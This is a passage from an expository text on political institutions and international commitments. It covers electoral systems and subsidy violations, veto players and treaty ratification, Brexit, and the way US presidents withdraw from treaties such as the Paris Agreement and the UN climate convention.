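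Comparisons within one country avoid some of these problems, since its districts share a national history. Switzerland now uses proportional representation in districts of very different sizes. *Electoral rules and voting for protection*, by the same two authors, examines Swiss legislators' votes on trade from 2003 to 2023. Its preliminary finding is that politicians from larger districts became more protectionist after the recent trade wars began, the opposite of what Rogowski's argument would suggest.

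### Where the beneficiaries live

The steel example depends on all the workers being in four districts. If they were spread evenly, each district would have 200, and the 40 who switched to party A would rarely decide a seat. A party in a majoritarian system therefore gains little by helping a scattered industry. Under proportional representation, scattered votes count as much as any others. In Sweden, an extra 2 per cent of the vote can bring a party seven seats. The country's scattered forest sector employed less than 1 per cent of the population but received 10 per cent of industrial subsidies, according to figures published in 1983.

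Rickard (2012), in *Electoral Systems, Voters' Interests and Geographic Dispersion*, tested this idea with data on manufacturing subsidies in 14 European countries from 1976 to 1996. Her index of concentration, C, is zero when manufacturing jobs are spread in the same way as all other jobs, and it reached 0.13 in her data. Her main estimate of how much more proportional governments spent on these subsidies, in percentage points of total government spending, was

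1.55 − 40.7C

Proportional governments spend about 1.5 points more than majoritarian ones when concentration (C) is zero, but about 2.5 points less when it is 0.1. Proportional governments spent significantly more at the levels of concentration found in 67 per cent of the sample, and majoritarian governments spent significantly more at those found in nearly 15 per cent. The comparison includes few majoritarian countries, mainly Britain and France, although excluding Britain did not change the key results.

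In Rickard's study of 68 countries between 1990 and 2006, by contrast, majoritarian governments devoted 1.5 to 2.5 percentage points more of their budgets to subsidies, depending on how she classified voting systems. The two studies cover different countries and industries, so geography may account for the difference. Neither study measured violations, and governments can spend heavily on subsidies without breaking any rule.

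In the 68-country study, EU members spent about 3.4 percentage points less on subsidies than non-members, but WTO members spent no less than other countries. The European Commission can order a company to repay an illegal subsidy with interest, which removes much of what a government hoped to give its voters. The gap between EU members and non-members is larger than the gap between voting systems, so strong enforcement may matter more than electoral rules, although EU members differ from other countries in many ways.

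Countries with proportional voting systems also break subsidy rules. In *Spending to Win* (2018), Rickard examined two violations of EU rules, a French programme for Cognac producers and a subsidy for winemakers in Austria, which has a proportional system. She attributed the differences between the schemes to each country's voting system and economic geography. In Norway, which also has a proportional system, she found that parties directed subsidies to districts where they had more supporters. Legislators also have more reason to divert money to their own areas if voters can choose individual candidates from a party's list.

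Economic hardship can increase the pressure to break commitments under any voting system. Rickard also reports that governments of both types gave industries more illegal help as it became costlier for workers to adjust to new conditions.

### Who gains, who votes and who notices

Xinyuan Dai's *The Conditional Nature of Democratic Compliance* (2006) offers a more general explanation that doesn't assume voters want compliance. It uses game theory to model a government facing groups that gain from an agreement and groups that lose from it. Elections make the government more responsive to these groups, but whether that helps compliance depends on how much electoral influence each group has and how well informed it is.

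A simplified calculation, not taken from Dai's model, shows how this can work. Suppose 300,000 people would vote against a government for breaking an environmental agreement, but only 2 per cent of them would hear about the breach, so the government would lose 6,000 votes. Another 10,000 people work in polluting factories and would vote against the government for keeping the agreement. If 90 per cent of them noticed, keeping the agreement would lose the government 9,000 votes, 3,000 more than breaking it.

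If a campaign raises awareness among the first group to 4 per cent, a breach loses the government 12,000 votes, and it does better to comply. But if the factories are in swing districts, where each vote is worth twice as much to the government, complying loses it the equivalent of 18,000 votes, and a breach is again the better choice. A government that fears losing office will respond more strongly to these incentives, whether they favour compliance or a breach.

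In *Why Comply?* (2005), Dai argued that domestic groups can help enforce international agreements because the agreements affect them differently. A government is probably more likely to keep a promise if the groups that benefit from it are organised and can tell when the government is breaking it. Foreign governments can therefore consider these groups as well as the voting system.

### How far do the findings on subsidies carry?

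There is much less evidence from outside trade. Rickard suggested that the electoral importance of narrow producer groups might help explain why the United States refused to ratify the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 agreement to limit greenhouse gas emissions, but the Senate's two-thirds requirement is an obvious alternative explanation. Britain and Canada both have majoritarian elections and both ratified the protocol, yet Britain met its target and Canada withdrew. Bowen, Broz and Schneider's (2025) review of research on international organisations emphasises how domestic institutions affect the way people's preferences shape foreign policy, but this does not establish that one voting system produces better compliance.

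Some security promises resemble a ban on subsidies. An arms control treaty, for example, may close a weapons factory in one town while making the whole country slightly safer, so the factory's workers could have more influence under majoritarian rules. A promise to defend an ally, by contrast, has no obvious local loser, and a war affects and interests far more voters than a steel subsidy does. Cowhey's argument about parties protecting their national reputations is therefore more plausible for alliance promises.

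Secrecy also limits the comparison. A subsidy wins votes only if the people who benefit know about it, but a government running a forbidden weapons programme has to hide it from most voters. Rickard's mechanism therefore explains open breaches better than secret ones.

Limits on technology could have the same uneven effects as a subsidy ban. Restricting exports of chipmaking machines, for instance, might hurt a few companies in one region while benefiting many countries. The region's voters would then matter more under majoritarian rules. But a technology company can matter to a government because of the taxes it pays, its investment or its military value, even if it employs few people. Studies that measure an industry's influence by where its workers live would miss much of that power.

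## Do presidential systems with divided powers keep promises better than parliamentary ones?

A president who would win votes by breaking an international promise may first have to persuade a legislature that wants to keep it. Cowhey thought this made American commitments more believable. A prime minister with a solid majority doesn't face this obstacle. This seems to give presidential systems an advantage, but the vetoes that protect a promise can also stop a country from making it or carrying it out. Most of the statistical research is about which countries join agreements, which doesn't show whether they keep them.

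### A promise on a scale from 0 to 10

In *Veto Players* (2002), the political scientist George Tsebelis argued that large policy changes become harder as the number of veto players grows, as their aims diverge and as each becomes more united internally. He counted parties as well as institutions, so his theory applies to a coalition cabinet as much as to a president facing a senate.

Suppose a country's trade policy can lie anywhere from 0 (closed) to 10 (fully open). An agreement holds it at 6, and a reversal would return it to 2. Each veto player prefers whichever policy is closer to their favourite point on the scale.

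Suppose an international agreement has moved a country's policy from 2 to 6 on a numerical scale, and each political actor prefers whichever policy is closer to its own position. A president at 3 wants to return to 2, but a legislature at 7 prefers 6 and refuses, so the agreement survives. In a parliamentary country where a single party at 3 controls both the cabinet and the legislature, nobody can block the reversal, and policy returns to 2 at once.

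The agreement is safer in the president's country only while the legislature's position is above 4, the midpoint between 2 and 6, because such a legislature prefers the agreement to a full reversal. If an election moves the legislature to 3.5, the president can reverse the agreement despite the division of powers. A legislature at 5 would refuse to go back to 2 but would accept a smaller retreat to 4.5, which is closer to its own position than 6. Foreign partners can therefore see a promise weakened even when nobody has the votes to repeal it. Only a legislature at 6 or above blocks every retreat.

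Adding veto players doesn't always help either. If the president is at 3 and the legislature at 7, a second chamber at 5 would make no difference, because it would accept every change that both of them accept. Tsebelis called this absorption. Policy can be harder to change in a country with two veto players who disagree than in one with five who think alike.

Now suppose that policy starts at 2, and a president at 7 negotiates an agreement to raise it to 6. A legislature at 3 prefers 2 to 6, so it votes the agreement down. If the president can ratify without a vote but needs a new law or a budget to open the market, the legislature can refuse to pass it. Policy then stays at 2 and the country is in breach. A single party at 7 with a parliamentary majority could have ratified the agreement and carried it out. Vetoes therefore help foreign partners only once the promised change has happened.

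### Bargaining abroad and at home

Robert Putnam described a leader's position as a two-level game in *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988). The leader bargains both with foreign governments and with the people at home who have to ratify the result. Putnam used the term "win-set" for all the agreements those people would accept. A deal is possible only if it lies in the win-sets of both countries.

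In the example, a legislature at 3 that can keep policy at 2 accepts anything up to 4. If the foreign partner insists on at least 5, there is no deal, however much the president wants one. A legislature at 3.75 would accept anything up to 5.5, which leaves room for a deal between 5 and 5.5. The president can then tell a partner who asks for 6 that the legislature would never agree. A reluctant legislature can thus get its country better terms, an idea usually credited to the economist Thomas Schelling, but a slightly more reluctant one can prevent any deal.

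Putnam also distinguished leaders who choose to break an agreement (voluntary defection) from leaders who want to keep it but cannot get enough support at home (involuntary defection). Veto players make voluntary defection harder and involuntary defection more likely. A foreign government dealing with a president whose opponents control the legislature should therefore worry most before the agreement is ratified and the necessary laws have passed.

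Costa Rica's entry into a free trade agreement with its neighbours and the United States shows how long this period can last. The governments signed the agreement in 2004. In early 2006 a Costa Rican presidential candidate threatened to veto it, and Mansfield, Milner and Pevehouse (2007), in *Vetoing Co-operation*, noted that his party might also win enough legislative seats to prevent ratification. He narrowly lost. Voters approved the agreement by a small margin in a 2007 referendum. The legislature still had to pass a series of laws to carry it out, and the agreement did not take effect in Costa Rica until January 2009.

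### Do more vetoes mean fewer agreements?

Mansfield and colleagues used data on 194 countries from 1950 to 1999 to study preferential trade agreements, in which members give one another better access to their markets than they give outsiders. They scored each country's veto players from 0 to 1. The score rises with the number of branches of government outside the executive's control, and rises further when other parties control those branches. The United States therefore scores higher under divided government.

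Raising one country's score from the average, about 0.18, to the maximum cut the predicted chance that a pair of countries would form an agreement in a given year by more than half. Raising both countries' scores cut it by more than three-quarters. These estimates account for the countries' trade, alliances, distance and level of democracy. The chance was already low, since fewer than 1 per cent of pairs formed an agreement in an average year.

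Using data up to 2005, Mansfield and Milner (2010), in *Votes, Vetoes, and Preferential Trading Agreements*, found that a country with few veto players was about 35 per cent more likely to ratify a trade agreement than one with many. They reasoned that a leader has to win over each reluctant veto player by changing the agreement or offering something else, and that either one requires giving something up. Leaders can rarely exempt every sensitive industry, because foreign governments tend to want the concessions that veto players oppose most. But Elsig and Allee (2017), in *Veto Players and the Contents of Preferential Trade Agreements*, found that veto players can be willing to accept an agreement while influencing what it includes and leaves out.

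Spilker and Koubi (2016), in *The effects of treaty legality and domestic institutional hurdles*, recorded whether about 160 countries had ratified each of about 220 environmental treaties in each year from 1950 to 2000. Countries that require an ordinary legislative majority were no less likely to ratify than countries where the executive can ratify alone. Their estimate of −0.39 for a supermajority requirement, such as the American Senate's two-thirds, implies that it reduced the odds of ratification in a given year by roughly a third (e^(−0.39) ≈ 0.68). The United States alone does not explain this reduction.

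The content of a treaty also mattered. Spilker and Koubi called a treaty "hard" if it had at least two of three features: precise targets, monitoring and enforcement, and a procedure for settling disputes. A hard treaty that needed a supermajority had less than half the predicted chance of ratification of a soft treaty that needed a simple majority. So the treaties from which partners could learn most about a country's behaviour are also harder to get through its legislature. A weakness of the study is that it applied each country's constitutional rules as of 2007 to the whole period, although the results held when Spilker and Koubi left out countries in political transition.

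Kiesow Cortez and Gutmann (2017) made the most direct comparison of presidential and parliamentary government in *Domestic institutions and the ratification of international agreements*. They counted the new treaties that 99 democracies entered each year from 1975 to 2010. Presidential democracies did not enter significantly more or fewer treaties than the rest. Of four measures of domestic checks, only one had a statistical link with the number of treaties, and it was weak.

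They suggested that two opposing incentives might cancel out. A government with few checks at home has trouble convincing investors and citizens that its policies will last, so it may sign treaties to reassure them. In a related paper, *Domestic Institutions and the Political Economy of International Agreements*, Kiesow Cortez added that a government may use a treaty to stop its successors from undoing its reforms. A government with many checks may instead use treaties to put pressure on opponents at home. For example, it might accept an International Monetary Fund loan whose conditions match the reforms it already wanted, so that its opponents can't reject the reforms without endangering the loan.

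The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies covered different treaties and countries. Kiesow Cortez and Gutmann pooled all kinds of treaties, including many that don't threaten anyone's livelihood. Trade agreements expose particular industries to competition, which gives veto players a reason to object. The trade studies also included autocracies, many of which have almost no veto players, while Kiesow Cortez and Gutmann compared only democracies.

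These figures don't show whether countries kept the agreements they joined. A country that joins half as many agreements as its neighbour may be the more reliable partner if its legislature rejected only agreements the country would have broken.

### What a president pays for the Senate's consent

Some presidents can get a treaty approved only by giving senators something in return. Kreps, Saunders and Schultz, in *The Ratification Premium* (2018), asked why this is harder for doves, who are keen to reduce military spending, than for hawks. In their model, a politician's satisfaction is

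(1 − m) + g × m/(m + n)

where m is the share of national resources that the country spends on its military, n is the share its rival spends, and g is how much the politician values success against the rival. The first part is what remains for everything else. Hawks have a high g.

To illustrate the difficulty with invented numbers, suppose the country spends 0.2 and its rival 0.25. A hawk with a g of 1 would like to spend 0.25 and would accept cuts only if the rival could be trusted to make them too. A dove with a g of 0.64 would like to spend 0.15 and would welcome cuts even if the rival made none. Most senators know less than the president about the rival's intentions. If a hawk signs a treaty, they can infer that it is probably safe, but a dove might sign even if the rival couldn't be trusted.

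A dovish president can get around this by winning the endorsement of a senator who knows the subject and is more hawkish than most. The endorsement persuades other senators even if they know that the president made a concession to get it, such as higher spending on weapons that the treaty doesn't cover. An expert would demand a much larger concession to endorse an unsafe treaty, so if the concession is modest, other senators can conclude that the treaty is reasonably safe.

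Kreps and colleagues compared two pairs of arms control agreements with the Soviet Union or Russia. In 1972 the Senate approved President Nixon's agreements by 88 to 2. Nixon had promised the military new submarines and bombers, but his adviser Henry Kissinger later said the administration was "determined to do" this anyway. In 1979 President Carter, a Democrat with a reputation as a dove, needed Senator Sam Nunn's support for a second agreement, SALT II. Carter had proposed raising the defence budget by 3 per cent a year after inflation, and Nunn and two colleagues asked for at least 4 to 5 per cent. In December Carter announced an increase of about 4 per cent. Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan later that month, and Carter gave up on ratification.

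The later pair followed a similar pattern. The Senate approved George W. Bush's 2002 treaty with Russia unanimously, but it approved Barack Obama's New START treaty by only 71 votes to 26, after he had agreed to a major modernisation of the American nuclear arsenal. Four agreements are too few to rule out other explanations, such as the growing hostility between the parties. But they show that winning a legislature's consent can make a promise less valuable to the other side, since new weapons outside the treaty partly offset the cuts within it.

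Ratification is also a poor guide to compliance. Although SALT II never took legal effect, the United States broadly observed its limits until 1986.

### Do governments keep what legislatures approve?

Lisa Martin made the main case that legislatures improve compliance in *Democratic Commitments* (2000). She argued that a country's promises are more credible when its legislature has a regular, organised part in making foreign policy. The legislature's involvement shows foreign governments whether a promise has support, and members who have helped shape an agreement are less likely to obstruct it later. An executive that avoids the legislature may sign an agreement quickly but then struggle to carry it out. Martin expected this to hold in both parliamentary and presidential systems. She drew her evidence from American agreements, sanctions and food aid, and from European integration.

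The European cases provide the most direct evidence on compliance. To create a single market by the end of 1992, members of the European Community had to turn nearly 300 agreed measures into national law. Martin found that countries whose parliaments had a stronger organised role in European policy did this better. In Denmark, the leading example, ministers had to obtain a mandate from a parliamentary committee before negotiating in Brussels, so they rarely agreed to anything that parliament would later reject. Italy, where legislation had to survive disputes within large coalitions, was among the slowest.

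With only about a dozen countries, this comparison can't separate the effect of parliament from the effects of civil service quality or public attitudes to European law. It also doesn't show whether parliaments made governments keep their promises or stopped them from making promises they would have broken. A foreign partner who already has a ratified agreement may not care, since the agreement is more reliable in both cases. But if parliaments mainly screen out doubtful promises, giving them a larger role will produce fewer agreements without making any government more likely to keep a given promise.

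Yonatan Lupu (2015) tried to deal with this selection problem in research on human rights treaties, and found that the treaties had more effect in countries with stronger legislative veto players. A government that wants to restrict rights by law needs the legislature's votes, and it takes a greater risk if it represses people without legal authority. The finding is evidence about whether governments keep promises, but these promises concern how they treat their own people. Legislators who might become targets of repression have reasons to enforce such a treaty that they wouldn't have for a tariff agreement.

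Investors' behaviour is evidence of how credible a government's promise is, because they have to judge the promise before they know whether the government will keep it. In *The Interaction of International and Domestic Institutions*, Büthe and Milner (2012) studied foreign investment in developing countries. Trade agreements attracted more of it to democracies than to other countries, but being democratic had no consistent effect on its own. They gave two reasons for the difference: in a democracy, a separately elected body has to approve an agreement, and a free press makes it easier to learn about changes of policy. Their measure of democracy combines many features of a political system, so it can't show how much of the effect comes from the ratification vote, and it doesn't separate presidential from parliamentary democracies.

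The evidence that legislatures help governments keep their commitments is therefore stronger than the evidence that presidential systems do. Martin's best-performing country had a parliamentary system, and neither Lupu's finding nor Büthe and Milner's depends on having a separately elected president.

### Majorities, coalitions and minorities

Parliamentary governments also differ a good deal from one another. A single-party majority fits the example in which policy falls from 6 to 2 at once. A coalition of parties at 3 and 7 protects an agreement at 6 as well as a divided presidential system would, as long as the coalition lasts. But the party at 3 can sometimes replace its partner with one at 3.5 without an election, while a president must wait for voters to change the legislature.

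Coalition partners can also refuse new commitments. In February 2010 the Dutch cabinet collapsed because the Labour Party would not agree to extend the country's military mission in the Afghan province of Uruzgan, as NATO had requested. The troops left that year, as the government had planned in 2007, so the Netherlands broke no promise. But its allies learned that they couldn't count on a renewal.

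Sibel Oktay examined such governments in *Governing Abroad* (2022), using data on foreign policy events in thirty European countries and case studies of Denmark, the Netherlands and Finland. She found that how firmly a coalition acts abroad depends on the combination of its size, the ideological distance between its members and its relations with the opposition, and can't be predicted from the number of parties alone. This fits Tsebelis's point that veto players who agree don't constrain one another much. Like the studies of trade agreements, however, Oktay's work is mainly about what governments promise, and less about whether they follow through.

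A minority government has to find votes outside its own ranks, so opposition parties can act as veto players. Denmark usually has such governments, which made it reliable in the single market but a difficult ally in NATO. From 1982 to 1988 a centre-right minority government supported NATO's plan to station new American nuclear missiles in Europe, but most members of parliament did not. They made ministers attach Danish reservations to NATO statements, and in December 1982 they suspended Denmark's contribution to the missile bases. The outcomes differed because parliament, which had the same power over both policies, supported the single market but not the missile plan.

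### One British treaty under two governments

In Britain, ministers negotiate and ratify treaties, but Parliament has to pass any law needed to carry them out. Under the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010, ministers must normally put a treaty before Parliament for 21 sitting days before they ratify it. If the House of Commons votes against ratification, ministers can explain why they want to go ahead, which starts another 21 days. The Commons can object again each time, so it could block a treaty indefinitely. But the Act doesn't guarantee a vote, and the government controls most of the Commons timetable. The Act also doesn't cover withdrawal from treaties.

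The unelected House of Lords has less power, because ministers can override its objection by publishing their reasons. In January 2024 the Lords voted to delay ratifying an asylum treaty with Rwanda until the treaty's protections for asylum seekers were in place. Ministers ratified it that April. Three months later Labour won a large majority and abandoned the scheme.

A 2018 law added a requirement that the Commons approve Britain's agreement on leaving the European Union. Theresa May led a minority government that depended on a small party from Northern Ireland. She spent more than a year negotiating the agreement, and then the Commons rejected it three times between January and March 2019. Her problem was the one Putnam described, in which a leader wants to keep a bargain but can't get it ratified. In December 2019 her successor, Boris Johnson, won a majority of 80 seats, and Parliament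 passed the law for a revised agreement within six weeks.

The British government's Commons majority made it easy to ratify the Brexit withdrawal agreement, and also to go back on it. In September 2020 the government introduced the Internal Market Bill, which would have let ministers override parts of the agreement that dealt with Northern Ireland. A cabinet minister told the Commons that the bill would break international law "in a very specific and limited way". The government's most senior legal official resigned. Some Conservative MPs objected but settled for a promise that the Commons would vote before ministers used the new powers, and the bill passed the Commons by 340 votes to 256.

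In November the Lords removed the disputed clauses by a large majority. The Lords can usually delay a bill for only about a year, but even that was a serious threat because ministers wanted the powers by 31 December, when the new arrangements for Northern Ireland would begin. Meanwhile, the European Union had started legal proceedings, arguing that the bill already breached the duty of good faith, and Britain still wanted a trade deal with the EU. The government dropped the clauses in December after the two sides agreed on how to apply the Northern Ireland terms.

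The veto-player argument correctly predicts the risk that the European Union faced from a single-party majority, but it explains less well why the agreement survived. The Lords' resistance helped, but the government gave way only once it had a settlement with the European Union. This suggests that F, the loss it would have suffered abroad by breaking the agreement, probably mattered at least as much.

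American institutions might not have prevented a similar attempt. Congress can override a treaty in domestic law by passing a later statute. A president whose party controls both houses could therefore try what Johnson tried, although the Senate's rules usually let 41 of its 100 members block a bill.

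## Can one leader abandon an agreement that a legislature approved?

Boris Johnson's ministers needed a new law to override part of the Brexit agreement, which gave the House of Lords a chance to resist. An American president can usually leave a whole treaty just by sending a letter. The Constitution gives the Senate a vote on joining a treaty but has no rule about leaving one. If the president can withdraw without the legislature's approval, even a legislature that firmly supports the agreement, like the one at 7 on the earlier policy scale, can't stop the withdrawal.

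### Four kinds of American promise

American presidents make promises to other governments in four main forms.

| Form | Who must approve it | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|
| Senate treaty | The president and two-thirds of the senators present | In practice the president alone, unless Congress has passed a law against leaving |
| Executive agreement backed by statute | The president and a simple majority in both houses, before or after the negotiations | Usually the president, but only Congress can repeal the laws that carry it out |
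| Executive agreement by the president alone | The president | The president |
| Political pledge | The president | The president, without legal notice |

The Senate approved the 1949 treaty that founded NATO, while Congress passed a statute in 1994 approving the agreement that created the WTO. The president made the 1981 deal that freed American hostages in Iran on his own authority. All three were binding under international law, unlike a political pledge, which a president can drop without breaking a treaty.

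Congress can override any of these promises by statute, but the president can veto the bill. It is therefore much easier for a president to leave an agreement than for Congress to stop the withdrawal.

### How presidents came to leave treaties on their own

Presidents used to share the power to end treaties with Congress, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Separation of Powers and NATO Withdrawal* (2026). In 1798, shortly before hostilities with France, Congress passed a law ending four treaties with it. During the nineteenth century Congress often authorised or instructed the president to give notice that the United States was ending a treaty. When Congress called for an end to a treaty with Britain over the Oregon Territory, Secretary of State James Buchanan told the American envoy in London that "Congress have spoken their will upon the subject" and that the president had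 a duty to conform. In 1899 the McKinley administration ended parts of a commercial treaty with Switzerland without asking Congress. Over the following century it became normal for presidents to end treaties this way.

The main legal challenge came after President Carter announced in December 1978 that he would recognise the government in Beijing and end the American defence treaty with Taiwan. The treaty allowed either side to leave with a year's notice. Senator Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress sued. A district judge ruled for them, but an appeals court reversed the decision. In *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979) the Supreme Court threw the case out without hearing argument. Four of the nine justices called the dispute a political question, meaning one that Congress and the president must settle themselves. A fifth, Lewis Powell, thought it was too early to rule because Congress had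 not formally opposed the president. The treaty ended on 1 January 1980.

The Supreme Court therefore never ruled that a president acting alone may withdraw from a treaty. But later presidents did so, and courts dismissed the lawsuits members of Congress brought against them.

In December 2023 Congress took the kind of formal position that Powell had found missing, though only on one treaty. The U.S. Code's *Limitation on withdrawal from the North Atlantic Treaty Organization* forbids the president to "suspend, terminate, denounce, or withdraw" from the NATO treaty without the consent of two-thirds of the senators present or an act of Congress. The Congressional Research Service's *The North Atlantic Treaty* explains that the law also bars using federal money to support a withdrawal. According to the legal publication Lawfare, the drafters wanted to give Congress the strongest possible position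 in court.

The Justice Department has claimed that laws limiting the president's power to leave a treaty are unconstitutional. The claim arose from the Treaty on Open Skies, whose members let one another fly unarmed observation aircraft over their territory. In 2019 Congress required the president to give it 120 days' warning before leaving. President Trump did not give that warning before he notified the other members in 2020 that the United States would leave. In an opinion that year, the Justice Department argued that the decision to leave a treaty belongs exclusively to the president. The Congressional Research Service notes that the executive branch appears never to have made so broad a claim before.

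A court might not accept the argument. In 2012 the Supreme Court held that judges should normally decide whether a statute conflicts with the president's constitutional powers, which makes it harder to dismiss a case about NATO as a political question. A president who defied the statute could then win only by showing that the president alone has the power to withdraw. But American courts hear only plaintiffs who have suffered a specific injury that a ruling could remedy, and members of Congress have often failed that test in disputes over foreign policy.

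Even if the law holds, it protects only membership. The NATO treaty leaves each ally to take whatever action it "deems necessary" when another is attacked, so a president could stay in the alliance and do very little.

### Do Senate treaties last longer?

A two-thirds vote in the Senate might still make an agreement last longer, if presidents are more reluctant to abandon agreements that had such wide support. In *Giving the Treaty a Purpose*, the legal scholar Julian Nyarko examined 7,966 agreements that the United States concluded between 1982 and 2012. He recorded when each one disappeared from *Treaties in Force*, the government's annual list of its agreements.

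He analysed the list with survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live. It estimates the chance that an agreement in force one year will have ended by the next, and it can include agreements that are still in force. Small differences in this yearly chance add up. In a hypothetical case where 2 per cent of treaties and 4 per cent of executive agreements ended each year, 67 per cent of the treaties would remain after 20 years but only 44 per cent of the executive agreements.

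Nyarko found that treaties lasted longer than executive agreements, even after he controlled for the president in office, the subject, the partner country and the degree of divided government. He compared the treaty to a "pinky promise" and warned that if the United States stopped using treaties, it would lose a way of showing how serious it was about a commitment.

But an agreement can disappear from the list because it has achieved its purpose. In *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, the political scientist Barbara Koremenos (2019) objected that Nyarko had not controlled for how long each agreement was supposed to last. Many executive agreements set the terms for shipments of surplus American crops to poorer countries. The United States and Taiwan concluded four of these between 1957 and 1967, changing the goods and quantities each time. Nyarko's method would count each expiry as a failure,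 even though the cooperation continued.

Suppose that no government ever breaks or leaves an agreement, but that 40 of every 100 executive agreements are designed to expire after five years and no treaties are. After ten years, all the treaties would still be in force, but 40 per cent of the executive agreements would have expired. The expiry dates alone would make treaties look far more durable, even though governments kept both kinds of agreement equally reliably.

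Koremenos studied a random sample of 234 international agreements, 76 of which included the United States. Among these 76, executive agreements were much more likely than treaties to have a fixed end date. They also tended to cover subjects in which future conditions were hard to predict. Governments may agree to more on such subjects if they know they can renegotiate. The 1962 coffee agreement set export quotas for a limited period, which made it acceptable both to Brazil, then the dominant producer, and to African countries whose output was growing. Brazil's share of the quotas fell from 39.2 per cent under that agreement to 30.8 per cent under the 1983 one. By contrast, some of the human rights treaties that the United States has joined indefinitely are vague enough to require little change in its behaviour.

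Her sample doesn't show how much of Nyarko's gap comes from planned expiry, so some of the difference may be real. Even if it is, the Senate's vote may not be the cause. Presidents probably submit a treaty when they expect broad support, and agreements with broad support should last longer whatever their legal form. Nyarko's data also stop in 2012, before the best-known recent withdrawals.

### The Iran nuclear deal

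In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, five other powers and the European Union to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The text called the steps on both sides "voluntary measures", and the State Department described it as a set of political commitments. Congress gave itself 60 days to review the deal. Most members of both houses opposed it, but a Senate motion to move against it got 58 of the 60 votes it needed. Congress therefore neither approved nor blocked the deal.

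In 2015, forty-seven Republican senators warned Iran's leaders in an open letter that the next president could revoke a nuclear agreement "with the stroke of a pen" if Congress had not approved it. President Trump withdrew from the deal in May 2018, although international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to its limits.

The president could act alone because Congress had written many of the sanctions on Iran into law but allowed the president to waive them. President Obama issued waivers, and President Trump stopped renewing them. The Congressional Research Service's *Withdrawal from International Agreements* explained that the president and Congress could reimpose sanctions under domestic law even if this violated international law. Whether it did was debatable, since a UN Security Council resolution had endorsed the nuclear deal.

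Iran had shipped out most of its enriched uranium before the main sanctions relief began, so it had already given up something valuable when the United States left the deal. Iran began to exceed the deal's limits in 2019. Britain, France and Germany triggered the return of UN sanctions in September 2025, and the following month Iran declared that the deal's restrictions no longer applied.

### In and out of the Paris Agreement

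Under the 2015 Paris Agreement, each country sets its own plan for reducing greenhouse gas emissions. President Obama brought the United States into the agreement in 2016 without a vote in Congress. Supporters of this decision pointed to existing American law and to the UN climate convention, an earlier treaty that the Senate had approved.

President Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement. The agreement doesn't let a country give notice of withdrawal during its first three years as a party, and the notice takes effect a year later. The exit therefore came on 4 November 2020, the day after Trump lost the presidential election (Huikuri and Shim 2024, *Never Let Me Go*). Joe Biden moved to rejoin on his first day in office, and the United States was out for only 107 days.

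Trump ordered a second withdrawal on the day he returned to office in January 2025. By then the three-year period had passed. The United Nations' official notice to other governments, *United States of America* (2025), lists the withdrawal as made on 27 January 2025 and taking effect a year later. When the exit took effect, the White House called it an "America First victory", according to E&E News' *So long, Paris* (2026).

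### The order of January 2026

On 7 January 2026, Trump ordered the government to leave 66 international bodies. *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), the order's text in the Federal Register, lists 35 bodies outside the United Nations and 31 within it. They include the International Lead and Zinc Study Group and the UN Population Fund. Some, such as the UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs, have no membership for a country to give up. For the UN bodies, the order defines withdrawal as ending participation or funding "to the extent permitted by law".

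The most important item was the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, a treaty the Senate approved in 1992 by voice vote, without opposition. It requires countries to report their emissions and is the basis for the Paris Agreement, which only members of the convention may join. Trump had stayed in the convention throughout his first term.

The order left it unclear whether he would formally leave the treaty, so other governments had to wait for a notice of withdrawal. The United Nations' *United States of America* (2026) records that the United States gave notice on 27 February 2026, effective 27 February 2027.

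*Legal and Practical Implications of the U.S. Withdrawal*, a Just Security article by the former American climate negotiator Sue Biniaz and the law professor Jean Galbraith, describes the mainstream view that a president may leave a Senate-approved treaty if international law allows it and neither the Senate's resolution of approval nor a statute restricts it. The climate convention met these conditions. Other scholars disagree, arguing that presidents' frequent withdrawals from treaties don't prove that the law allows them, according to E&E News' *Trump erased the Senate's 1992 vote on a climate treaty*. Harold Koh, a former State Department legal adviser, has argued that leaving should require as much participation by Congress as joining did.

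Congress's behaviour is ambiguous, because it never passed a law against leaving the convention but, as Lawfare notes, kept funding climate programmes connected with it. Inside Climate News' *As the Trump Administration Withdraws From Climate Treaties* reports that legal experts expected environmental groups to sue, though one warned that judges might again call withdrawal a political question.

The United States is still legally a member of the convention. It sent no official delegation to the summit in Turkey in November 2026, but Volcovici (2026), in *Absent officially, unofficially 'America is all in' at COP31*, found many American governors and members of Congress there. Encouraged by Democratic victories in that month's congressional elections, they promised a return to the Paris Agreement. The new Congress will meet almost two months before the withdrawal takes effect, but it would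 have to override the president's veto to stop the withdrawal by law.

A later president could probably rejoin quickly. Biniaz and Galbraith argue that the Senate's 1992 approval remains valid unless the Senate repeals it, so no new vote would be necessary. The United States would rejoin the convention 90 days after submitting the papers, and could rejoin the Paris Agreement 30 days later. If it doesn't begin this process until a new president takes office in January 2029, it will have been outside the Paris Agreement for more than three years, compared with 107 days the first time.

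### Do these exits refute Cowhey?

Cowhey's claim that a major reversal needs a change of party in both the White House and Congress is wrong as a general rule. Democrats controlled the House when Trump gave notice in November 2019 that he was leaving the Paris Agreement. The House had voted 231 to 190 that May to deny him the money to withdraw, but the Republican Senate never took up the bill. Democrats still held the House when he left the Treaty on Open Skies. Carter ended the Taiwan treaty when his own party controlled Congress, as it had for more than two decades.

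The rule works better for promises that depend on statutes. A president cannot repeal a law by sending a letter, so the NATO statute might constrain one who wants to leave the alliance. But Congress could pass it in 2023 only because the provision was in a large defence bill and President Biden was willing to sign. If Congress waits until a president wants to leave, it will probably need two-thirds of both houses to override a veto.

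Cowhey could also reply that presidents mostly leave agreements that Congress won't defend. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress did not oppose most withdrawals, and before 2023 it had passed nothing formally opposing withdrawal from a particular treaty. Presidents may have been more careful with NATO because they expected Congress to oppose them. Some of Cowhey's argument would then survive, but partners would be relying on a treaty's political support, which they can lose much more easily than a constitutional veto.

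The law on withdrawal also weakens Cowhey's account of the years he studied, because presidents were already ending treaties alone by the 1940s. The division of powers therefore can't fully explain why the United States stayed in NATO after the Republicans won in 1952. NATO's own rules protected the commitment more directly, because no member could leave until 1969, when the treaty had been in force for 20 years.

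### Where leaders need a vote to leave

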